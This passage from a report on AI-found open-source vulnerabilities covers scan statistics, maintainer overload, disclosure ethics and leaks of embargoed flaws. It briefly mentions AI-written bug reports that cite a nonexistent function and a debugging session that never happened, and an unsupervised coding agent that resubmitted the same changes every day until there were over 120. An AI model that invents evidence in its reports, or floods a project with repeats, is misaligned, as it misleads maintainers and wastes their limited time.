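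Anthropic regularly scans open-source code, whether or not a project has enrolled in the service. A project that leaves the service goes back to receiving human-reviewed reports. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects through its ordinary process by 2 November, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

### The Minnesota experiment on the Linux kernel

In the best-known case of researchers failing to ask a project first, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to show that an outsider could slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, inside patches that looked like small repairs. In August 2020 they sent such patches to kernel developers under false identities, according to the official report on the incident, quoted in Machek (2021). The patches were meant to introduce use-after-free bugs, in which a program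 keeps using memory it has already given up. The resulting paper called the patches "hypocrite commits", a commit being a recorded change to the code. The university's ethics board had exempted the study from review.

The kernel developers reacted the following April, when Aditya Pakki, also at Minnesota, submitted another faulty patch. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, told Pakki to stop sending patches known to be invalid. Pakki answered that they came from a new static analyser, a tool that searches code for mistakes without running it, and that its "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him. He prepared to undo 190 earlier patches from the university, set aside 68 more for manual review, and told maintainers to reject anything from a Minnesota address by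 default.

Lu defended the experiment, saying it had put no bug into the kernel, affected no users and fixed three real bugs. He regretted wasting maintainers' time. On 24 April the researchers apologised and admitted that they should have consulted the community and obtained permission (reproduced in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*). They later withdrew the paper.

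The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then had every Minnesota contribution rechecked. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results for 435 commits: 349 were correct, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, 25 had already been corrected by later commits, and 22 were obsolete or outside the inquiry. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports four hypocrite commits, one of them valid, and states that none got past review. It describes the April 2021 patches as poor work sent in good faith.

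So the deliberate flaws did little or no damage to Linux, and most of the harm came from the loss of trust. The Board thanked 85 developers for the re-review. One maintainer, Guenter Roeck, told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept small fixes from strangers. The patches that set off the ban seem to have come from a bad scanning tool, with no intent to do harm, but Kroah-Hartman could not tell them from sabotage. Anyone who sends unchecked AI findings in bulk runs the same risk, even with good intentions.

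Commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about how serious the ethical breach was. One thought it absurd to compare a few bad patches to medical experiments without consent. One of the researchers who had first complained about the paper replied that wasting people's time counts as harm if they never agreed to take part. David Wheeler cited two reports that call for informed consent: the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of US rules on research with human subjects, and the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapts it to computing.

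The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* welcome research on anything the project has made public, including its code, but require developers' explicit agreement before anyone studies their behaviour. Sending a patch counts as interacting with developers, who have consented to good-faith contributions but not to deliberately flawed ones. A company may therefore scan the kernel and report what it finds without asking first, but it would need maintainers' agreement if it sent reports partly to measure how they respond to AI-written text.

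### FFmpeg and Google

In 2025 FFmpeg quarrelled with Google over a real flaw that had been honestly reported. FFmpeg is a free tool for decoding and converting audio and video. Volunteers write most of it, and Chrome, Firefox and YouTube depend on it. In August, Niedermayer (2025) told the project's mailing list that OSS-Fuzz had 57 FFmpeg issues open, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. New issues were arriving faster, including fully AI-generated reports from Google's Big Sleep, and the stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late.

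Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero and Google DeepMind built to find vulnerabilities, found one in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, an old video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's volunteers fixed it, then complained publicly in late October, calling the finding "CVE slop" and asking why trillion-dollar companies should use AI to search volunteers' code without supplying fixes. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* summarized their demand that Google fund the project or stop sending it bugs.

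The deadline made things worse. In July 2025 Project Zero had begun a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which project had received the report. The announcements left out the technical details, and the usual 90-day deadline applied whether or not a patch was ready. According to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, Google argued that this speeds up fixes and strengthens accountability. That argument applies better to a phone maker that is slow to adopt someone else's patch than to a few volunteers who have to write one.

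FFmpeg was less justified in treating the bug as trivial. The tool can choose a decoder by inspecting the file, so an attacker can send a victim a video in a format nobody has used for decades, and any copy of FFmpeg that includes the decoder will try to read it. The volunteers could have left such decoders out of the standard build, and only they can make that choice for all downstream users.

Their complaint about money is stronger, because Google profits from YouTube and can afford to write a patch. Consent would not have solved that problem, since a project can agree to receive reports and still not have enough people to deal with them. Projects join OSS-Fuzz by choice, and FFmpeg still had 57 OSS-Fuzz issues waiting.

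### Should scanners have to ask?

Supporters of a consent rule can point to both disputes. Every report takes time from someone who may be unpaid, and the sender decides when that work becomes urgent. The Linux kernel's guidelines discourage surveys of developers as a one-way demand on busy people, and a report with no fix attached makes a similar demand. If the sender is also studying the maintainers, the rules on research with people apply as well.

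These are good reasons to ask a project before sending it reports in bulk, but they don't show that anyone should ask before reading its code. A better argument for asking before a scan is that the scan produces a list of unfixed flaws, which would harm the project's users if it leaked. But attackers can make a similar list without asking anyone, so a permission rule, like a limit on access to models, would mainly restrict the scanners who obey it.

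Users such as banks bear much of the harm if a library they rely on is insecure, and the licence entitles them to inspect its code. BNY and JPMorganChase have already used frontier models to find flaws in open-source packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If maintainers could veto scanning, they would be deciding for all these users, to whom they owe nothing under the licence.

Asking for consent is also hard. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) reports a study of open-source communities that began soon after the Minnesota affair and was deliberately open with the projects it examined. One of them had had more than 1,200 contributors. Some participants thought the researchers were being more careful than necessary, since the project was already open. No one running a scan could consult 1,200 people for each project,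 so in practice consent has to come from a core maintainer or an organisation that speaks for the project.

Some large foundations can scan their own projects. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation began doing so, with help from an Anthropic donation, after outside allies sent it usefully detailed Mythos-based results on two of its projects. TNW (2026) reported that from 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require open-source stewards, meaning organisations such as these that give projects lasting support, to keep a cybersecurity policy and report actively exploited flaws. Volunteers who publish code in their spare time are not stewards.

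Many projects have nobody to ask. Christopher Robinson, the Open Source Security Foundation's technology chief, told Infosecurity Magazine that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are "sunset, abandoned or retired, and yet still in use". The range is wide, and he didn't say how many of these projects are important. Even at the low end, about one project in six could never consent, so a strict consent rule would permanently bar well-meaning scanners from them.

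### Scanning freely and reporting on the project's terms

A compromise would let anyone scan public code but let each project decide how it receives reports and when flaws become public. Parts of this already exist. The Linux kernel project asks people who send patches from research to explain how they found the problem, how someone could reach it on a running system and how they tested the fix. Akrites, a Linux Foundation body that coordinates AI-found flaws, follows the affected project's embargo policy and requires anyone who submits a flaw to submit a patch too.

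Before sending a project a large number of findings, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace that the maintainers can sustain. It generally accepts their view of how severe a flaw is, but it decides when to publish. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish when a patch comes out or after a deadline, whichever is sooner. The deadline is 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, and maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Oddly, a project that volunteers for unreviewed reports gets no deadline on them, while one that never asked for anything may get 30 days.

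The compromise works well for reports. FFmpeg could have insisted on a patch with every finding, and Google could have supplied one or withheld the report. But if a project limits how many reports it accepts, the remaining flaws stay in the code and on the scanner's servers, where an attacker may find them in the meantime. Anthropic exempts flaws that attackers are already exploiting from any agreed pace, which is a reasonable minimum for every such arrangement.

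It is harder to let the project decide when a vulnerability is published, because a project that can choose any date can delay forever, as vendors did before fixed deadlines. Projects should be able to choose the date only up to a fixed limit. For volunteers who answer their reports, that limit should probably be longer than Anthropic's 30 days, since they can't hire anyone to help meet it.

An abandoned project has no terms to follow. If maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic plans to pass the flaw to an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline expires. Publishing would let users remove the software or repair their own copies, which the licence allows, but it would also tell attackers about a flaw that nobody will fix upstream. It would be better to first tell the distributors and companies that still ship the code, because they can patch it for their users before the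 details come out. The same approach would work for a project that refuses all reports. Robinson has made it a personal mission to find new maintainers for abandoned projects, which would at least give scanners somebody to ask.

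## How scan findings become fixes, and who does the work

A reported flaw may stay unrepaired for months even when the project's maintainers answer their email. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them from its scans, according to the company's public dashboard.

### Anthropic's findings, stage by stage

Anthropic starts from candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models have produced. It passes some of them to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, judge whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers without this check, in some cases because they asked for everything. Anthropic gives these totals for 2 November:

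| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| Reported in total, to 680 projects | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
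| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

About 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, were neither reviewed by outside firms nor sent out directly by Anthropic, and seem to have gone to nobody. The firms rejected only about 6% of the candidates they reviewed, but 69% of the findings they confirmed had not gone on to a maintainer by this route. Other people had already reported some of those flaws, and Anthropic blames limited capacity for many of the rest. Of the reports that did go out, 28.5% had drawn no reply and 87.6% had not led to a patch.

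When Anthropic launched the dashboard on 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. Since then, the number of reports has tripled and the patched share has doubled. Over that period, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

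### What the totals hide

The patched share makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports are recent. Anthropic logs its findings in coded form in a public ledger. In June, Garrity, of the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counted only ten undisclosed findings past their 90 days in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. VulnCheck's later *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in about two months. Even after excluding entries that Anthropic marked as duplicates or withdrew in that time, more than half were new, so their 90 days had probably not run out.

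The age of the reports explains only part of the gap. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that batch after more than five months. Some of the patches were presumably for later reports, which would make the actual share lower.

The 94.2% figure covers only the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic sends them the ones it thinks are most serious first, so the rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates. The firms also count a bug as real if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside their threat model. Some of the 6,009 will therefore never lead to a patch, however many engineers a project has.

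Anthropic has also been sending maintainers the same bug more than once. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by early October the company had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. A month later the total was 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings. The total for externally reviewed reports did not fall. By Anthropic's definition the duplicates are repeats within its own results, though Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's explanation is hardly better for maintainers, since they had to read the repeated reports.

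VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, far fewer than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, because it includes only ledger entries publicly marked as fixed. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repair, although it misses any patch that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Even when the original project has patched a flaw, users may not have installed the patch.

For comparison, GitHub (2023) reported that maintainers had fixed 80% of the flaws in its advisory database, and 96% of those reported by its own Security Lab. Maintainers had had longer to act on those reports, and most came from people who had already decided that the flaw was worth their time. The Security Lab also suggested fixes, helped test each new release, and gave maintainers more time when it was safe.

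### The load on maintainers

Anthropic is one of many senders of vulnerability reports. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some were getting hundreds at a time. OpenSSL's team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

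In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed researchers who ran the same AI tools and reported the same flaws. Even if each researcher sent only one careful report, the kernel's developers still had to identify the duplicates.

The curl project shows how a rise in reports affects a small team. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers handled them. Checking a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer. In October 2026, Stenberg set aside a weekend to catch up, but about ten new reports a day arrived afterward, and he spent most of the week sorting them (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October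 24, 2026*).

That surge led curl to handle lesser flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described all the key maintainers as overloaded and estimated that the team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity. The drawback is that attackers get early notice of minor flaws. By mid-November, the team had received more than 50 reports in public and had 18 CVEs waiting for the next release. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week, November 14, 2026* that it was a challenge to find room for developing curl at all.

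### Why curl stopped paying for flaws

A bug bounty makes sense when finding bugs takes a lot of work. Curl offered money because people needed a reason to spend days reading code that others had already checked many times. AI made it easy to produce a report but not to check one, which weakened the case for a bounty.

Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a valid flaw. Someone who must spend $200 worth of time on a report will write it only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of earning the reward. If a model can write the report for $1, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. At those odds, a maintainer who needs two hours to check each report would spend about ten hours per valid flaw in the first case and 2,000 in the second. These figures are invented, but in general a fixed reward attracts worse reports as they get cheaper to write.

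Stenberg ended the bounty for good in January 2026, after a flood of poor AI-written reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), his slides for a talk in October, includes a report that cited a nonexistent function and a debugging session that never took place. Another way to deter such reports would be to charge reporters a deposit, which they would lose if the report was junk. LeadDev reported that Stenberg opposed the idea. A deposit would also put off honest researchers who have little money or who often misjudge what a project counts as a vulnerability.

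Reports soon came back in large numbers without any payment, and this time most of them were good. Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that Stenberg had turned "180 degrees" on AI tools. He dated the wider improvement to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users stronger models. Ending the bounty probably removed some junk too, but the two changes came so close together that we can't tell from curl's experience how much each one helped. Stenberg now says that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security. Good reports also take longer to assess, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

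Curl's experience with Anthropic's OSS Scanner fits that judgment. The project joined after Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl, and on 5 November it received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong.

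Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Only 11% described what curl calls a vulnerability, and the project had recently raised its standard for the lowest category. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and its critics comes from this gap between real problems and vulnerabilities. A firm asked whether a bug is real will usually say yes, but a maintainer also has to decide whether it could harm anyone.

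Stenberg was glad to have the bugs reported, but said no user had ever run into them. Eleven were still open on 18 November, and he was thinking of leaving the programme if later batches were as trivial.

### What a useful report contains

A maintainer has to establish whether a reported flaw is real, whether it matters and how to fix it, and a good report shortens all three jobs. CNCF asks scanners to read the project's threat model first, leave out any findings it excludes, and provide a proof of concept that attacks the software through its normal interfaces. Models often copy a piece of the project's code into a test and attack the copy, which is easier, but the real program may be safe from the same attack. Some proofs of concept don't compile.

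CNCF also wants a tested fix and a person who has read everything and will answer questions. Robinson told Axios that many senders could no longer do this because they didn't understand the flaws their tools had found. Stenberg complained that AI-written reports are always far too long, even for simple bugs, and thought people still wrote reports much better.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, doubts that outsiders can help much even when they follow such rules. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that maintainers once owed researchers a prompt answer because their insight was rare and they kept it confidential. In his view, anyone can now get the same results from a model, but trustworthy judgment about which results are real is scarce. A maintainer who doesn't know the sender has to repeat the check anyway,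 and might as well run the model.

This goes too far for small projects. Curl has seven people to assess what a model produces, but a volunteer working alone may never run a scan, and would miss a serious flaw if outsiders stopped reporting. A GNOME developer took a more practical view in *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), arguing that most AI-written reports are now quite good and that maintainers should close the bad ones without feeling obliged to reply. After ten accurate reports from the same sender, a maintainer can also reasonably check the eleventh less thoroughly.

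### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In the Codename MDASH pilot, GitHub and its owner Microsoft tested how much work outsiders can do before they contact a project. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

A Microsoft model, MAI Cyber, did the scanning. GitHub's Security Lab then removed duplicates, and seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab reproduced the remaining flaws by hand and worked out how to repair them. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), they spent about two days per project on these checks. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report had usually taken half an hour to an hour before any repair could begin, and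 that the checked reports made the work much quicker.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws in the pilot (56%), compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. The comparison favors the pilot because its projects were better prepared than most. They came from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which gives each project training and $10,000. Anthropic reports to hundreds of projects, including some where nobody replies. Microsoft also had a product to promote, since it announced the next version of its model at the same time.

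Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached a released version, so most users were no safer yet. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. The pilot spared maintainers the work of sorting good findings from bad, but they still had to review, test and release the fixes.

It would also be expensive to copy. Covering the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard would take about six person-years if two days per project means one person's time, or about 40 if it means two days for all seven researchers. A large AI company could afford either, but it would have to find enough people who can do the job. Filtering thousands of findings down to 99 probably also threw out some real flaws.

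### How good AI-written patches are

A scanner that can also write the patch might seem to solve the maintainers' problem. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some to codebases of 4.5 million lines (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Models have improved a good deal since then, as GPT-5.4's results on CyberGym-E2E showed.

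That benchmark checks only that a patch stops the crash and passes the project's own tests. A maintainer also has to check that the patch fixes the underlying mistake, rather than just blocking one malformed file, and that it doesn't change untested behaviour that other programs rely on. In curl's batch, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the report and write the fix. The report that curl rejected as completely wrong proposed replacing safe code with code that contained the flaw it warned about.

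CNCF expects that the final fix will often differ from the suggested one, because maintainers know the code and can direct a model better than an outsider can. A suggested fix can still save time. OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* describes a team, funded by an Alpha-Omega grant, that scanned projects and found that maintainers valued the fixes it sent with its reports.

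Unsupervised agents can also overwhelm a project with patches. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* describes what happened when its author let a coding agent work on two of his own small projects while he was on a cruise. He came home to more than 120 proposed changes, of which only about five were distinct, because the agent had resubmitted them each day that he hadn't merged them. It had found real issues, but none of its changes was quite right. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

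### Who pays for the repair

Scanning costs much less than the work it creates. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before any fixes. Contrast Security has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the half hour is a guess, but curl's maintainers need longer for most reports.

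The people who fix vulnerabilities in open-source software are often unpaid, while the companies that benefit can use the code for free. An article for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarised by Zorz, cites an estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Funding is also very uneven. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million.

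In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast Security's example, that would pay for one working day on each of roughly 21,700 findings. Anthropic alone has more findings than that waiting, and the calculation leaves out the work of fixing them and the findings from every other scanner. GitHub pledged a further $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding for its Secure Open Source Fund, according to its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. The cloud credits can pay for computing but not for a maintainer's time.

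Money helps most when it pays for the time of someone who knows the code. CNCF asks companies to pay for professional triage and to let their expert employees work on shared projects. Akrites, the Linux Foundation's coordinating body, requires each member to lend one to ten engineers. Anthropic already pays outside firms to confirm its findings, and the dashboard suggests that additional money should go to the projects that receive those findings.

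### Limiting reports or requiring a fix

Two rules could make scanners carry more of the burden they create. One would let a scanner report flaws only as fast as the project repairs them. The other would require it to send a fix with every report.

A project could cap the number of open reports from each sender, much as curl caps proposed changes, since unread reports protect nobody. A sender at the cap could submit another report only after the project closed one, so it would have a reason to send its most serious findings first. Critical flaws should probably be exempt, and so should flaws already under attack, which Anthropic exempts from any agreed pace.

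However, a cap on each sender would not have helped the kernel developers, because their trouble came from many people reporting the same flaws. Only a limit on the total number of reports would have helped, and somebody would have to choose whose reports to accept. A limit also makes the backlog less visible without making it smaller.

A rule that asks scanners only for a patch would bring maintainers more careless reports to review, because a model can now write a plausible patch with very little effort. Writing a fix used to take some understanding and work, so the rule would once have discouraged such reports. Requiring a fix still looks fairer, particularly when the scanner is a rich company and the maintainer a volunteer. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), a study that searched GitHub for one common flaw, argues that discovering a vulnerability creates an ethical obligation to help the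 maintainers.

How much work a good patch saves depends on the project. Stenberg finds that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw, so most of curl's work would remain even if reports came with patches. A tested patch would help Netty much more, because repair is the bottleneck there. A rule that reports must include a patch shouldn't apply to everyone. If a student finds a way to break into OpenSSL but can't write safe cryptographic code, the project needs to hear about it that day.

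The best version would apply to organisations that report in bulk. They should have a person confirm each finding, test the suggested fix against the project's threat model as well as its test suite, and keep someone available until the release. The project should set the cap and be able to raise it, since the curl project asked for its 45 findings and another team may want all of theirs. Anthropic already tries to pace its reports, so a cap would mostly make that practice enforceable, but Anthropic would also hold unreported flaws for longer.

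## How findings leak and how long they can be kept secret

If a scanner reports flaws only as fast as maintainers can deal with them, the remaining findings stay in its files, where someone could steal or sell them. Others could also find the same flaws independently. Researchers have measured how often people rediscover flaws, but the evidence on theft and betrayal is limited to individual cases.

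### Theft from Mozilla's bug tracker

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tracks bugs in a public database called Bugzilla but restricts entries about unfixed security flaws to certain accounts. In September 2015 it announced that an attacker had been reading those entries through one such account. The attacker got the password from a breach of another website where the account's owner had also used it. Mozilla confirmed access going back to September 2014 and saw signs that it might have started a year earlier.

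The attacker had opened 185 restricted entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Firefox releases had already fixed 43 of those when the attacker read about them. The attacker could have used two of the other ten for less than a week, five for between a week and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla believed that the attacker had used one of the ten to steal files from the computers of visitors to a Russian news site.

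Quick repair limited the damage by making four-fifths of the severe flaws useless to the thief. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's records were still unfixed in November 2026, so someone who broke in then could have exploited them.

### An employee at HackerOne

HackerOne employs people to triage the reports submitted through its platform. In June 2022 a customer complained about a threatening message from a stranger describing a flaw that someone had already reported through the platform. HackerOne found from its logs that only one employee had opened every report that customers suspected had been copied. Over about eleven weeks, that employee had contacted seven customers under an alias, presented other people's findings as new, and collected a few bounties. HackerOne fired the employee.

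Stricter access rules would not have prevented this, because triage staff have to read the reports. HackerOne identified the culprit from its logs, but it checked them only after a customer noticed a suspicious message. An employee who had sold the reports to a criminal group would have been much harder to catch, because no customer would have received one. Anthropic's six outside review firms have similar access to its findings.

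### Microsoft's partners and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it publishes the patches, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. In May 2025 a researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's server software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft released patches on 8 July and later found that attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since 7 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, pointed out that the security companies had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and argued that somebody had leaked the details.

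The evidence for a leak from the programme is based on timing, and the attackers could instead have found the flaws themselves or stolen the details elsewhere. Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups based in China and investigated the programme, but did not publicly confirm a leak. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped giving some Chinese members sample attack code.

In 2012 an exploit for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared online before most users had patched. The researcher who had reported the flaw recognised his own test data in it. Microsoft traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech, a member of its programme for giving security companies early details of flaws, and expelled the company.

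Anyone who shares scan results before a fix is released risks a leak. About two dozen organisations see embargoed flaws on the Linux distributors' private lists, and coordinating bodies such as Akrites also share findings among their members. Early notice protects members' users on the day of release, so adding a member with many users protects more people, but each new member could also leak the findings.

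### The FinCEN breach and central stores

The most recent breach to raise questions about storing findings was at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On 24 November 2026, FinCEN announced that an intruder had reached "a limited subset of its systems", and the bureau took some of them offline. The Treasury also oversees Gold Eagle, the US government's clearing house for AI-found flaws.

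No report ties the FinCEN breach to vulnerability data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, noted that FinCEN had not disclosed what the attackers might have accessed. Trapnell (2026), in *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*, described only the intrusion and the shutdown. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, were helping to investigate. Investigators had found no evidence that the attackers breached the databases holding banks' reports or company ownership records. None of the three articles mentioned Gold Eagle, whose vulnerability reports arrive through VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University runs outside the Treasury.

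The breach is therefore not evidence either way about whether Gold Eagle's data is safe, but it adds to a poor record at the department in charge, which, Greig notes, hackers also breached in 2024 and 2025. On the same day, news broke of intrusions into unclassified systems at the CIA and at least two other spy agencies. Better-defended agencies have also failed to keep secrets. The Shadow Brokers, for example, published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency.

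Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, argued to Cybersecurity Dive that a central store lets attackers get everything from one place instead of having to break into more than a thousand projects and companies. But a volunteer's inbox is probably easier to break into than a well-run government system, and sending findings to a thousand inboxes gives an attacker a thousand chances, so a central store may even leak fewer flaws on average. When it does leak, though, it exposes thousands at once, and maintainers can't repair that many in the days before attackers start using them.

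### A patch that gave the flaw away

Maintainers of open-source software often have to reveal a flaw to fix it, because anyone can read the change. This happened quickly with Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws privately on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to the kernel's public networking mailing list. The patches included no description of what an attacker could do with the flaws. On 7 May he sent the details and an exploit to the Linux distributors' private mailing list.

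iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Kim had set an embargo until 12 May, but it lasted less than a day on that list. On 7 May, someone unconnected with him published details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then released everything with the distributors' agreement, although the other flaw still had no patch.

One of the exploits in circulation came from a programmer called SiCk. In a message headed *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) denied breaking the embargo and explained how the public fix had revealed enough to write the exploit. Another security researcher had remarked publicly that the fix resembled the repair for Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw disclosed a week earlier. SiCk read the fix, recognised the weakness and wrote the exploit without any contact with anyone on the private list.

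Rediscovery would have threatened the secret anyway. About nine hours after Kim reported one of the flaws, Kuan-Ting Chen reported it independently.

AI makes it easier to watch for such patches. Attackers used to need a skilled person to pick out the few important changes from thousands of routine ones, but a model can now read every change as it arrives. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents which turn public clues into exploits have weakened embargoes, and that projects need to patch and release faster.

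### How often people found the same flaw in 2017

An embargo protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw on their own. Two studies used very different data to try to measure how often attackers do, and reached different answers.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied 207 zero-day exploits from a private group that had been writing exploits since 2002. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. For a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year, and less than 1% in 90 days.

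*Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, searched more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the public records of Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL for flaws that more than one person had reported. It estimated that between 15% and 20% were discovered at least twice within a year. For Android, about 14% had a second discoverer within 60 days and 20% within 90.

At RAND's rate, fewer than one in a hundred secret findings would leak through rediscovery before the traditional 90-day disclosure deadline, compared with one in five at the Android rate.

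Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that professionals had turned into working exploits and kept secret, and many may have been hard to find. Their method also missed anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so 5.7% is best read as a minimum for that group. Herr and his co-authors studied flaws already reported in software that many people search, often for bounties, and these are likely easier to find than average. Their data also missed secret discoveries, and a flaw that the vendor fixed quickly had little time to be reported again.

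Both studies measured how often honest researchers, or others who published, found the same flaw, and used that as a substitute for observing attackers directly.

### What AI has done to rediscovery

AI scanning tools seem to have sharply raised the rate at which different people find the same bug in popular software. In April, Willison (2026) quoted figures from Willy Tarreau, who works on kernel security. The kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and five to ten a day by early 2026, most of them correct. Tarreau said the team was also seeing different people report the same bug every day, which had never happened before.

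Other maintainers described the same thing on oss-security, a public mailing list. Lang (2026), of Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using AI models had found the same issue while it was under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman added that for the Linux kernel, duplicate reports arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of Samba, which lets Linux and Windows machines share files, estimated that the project had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

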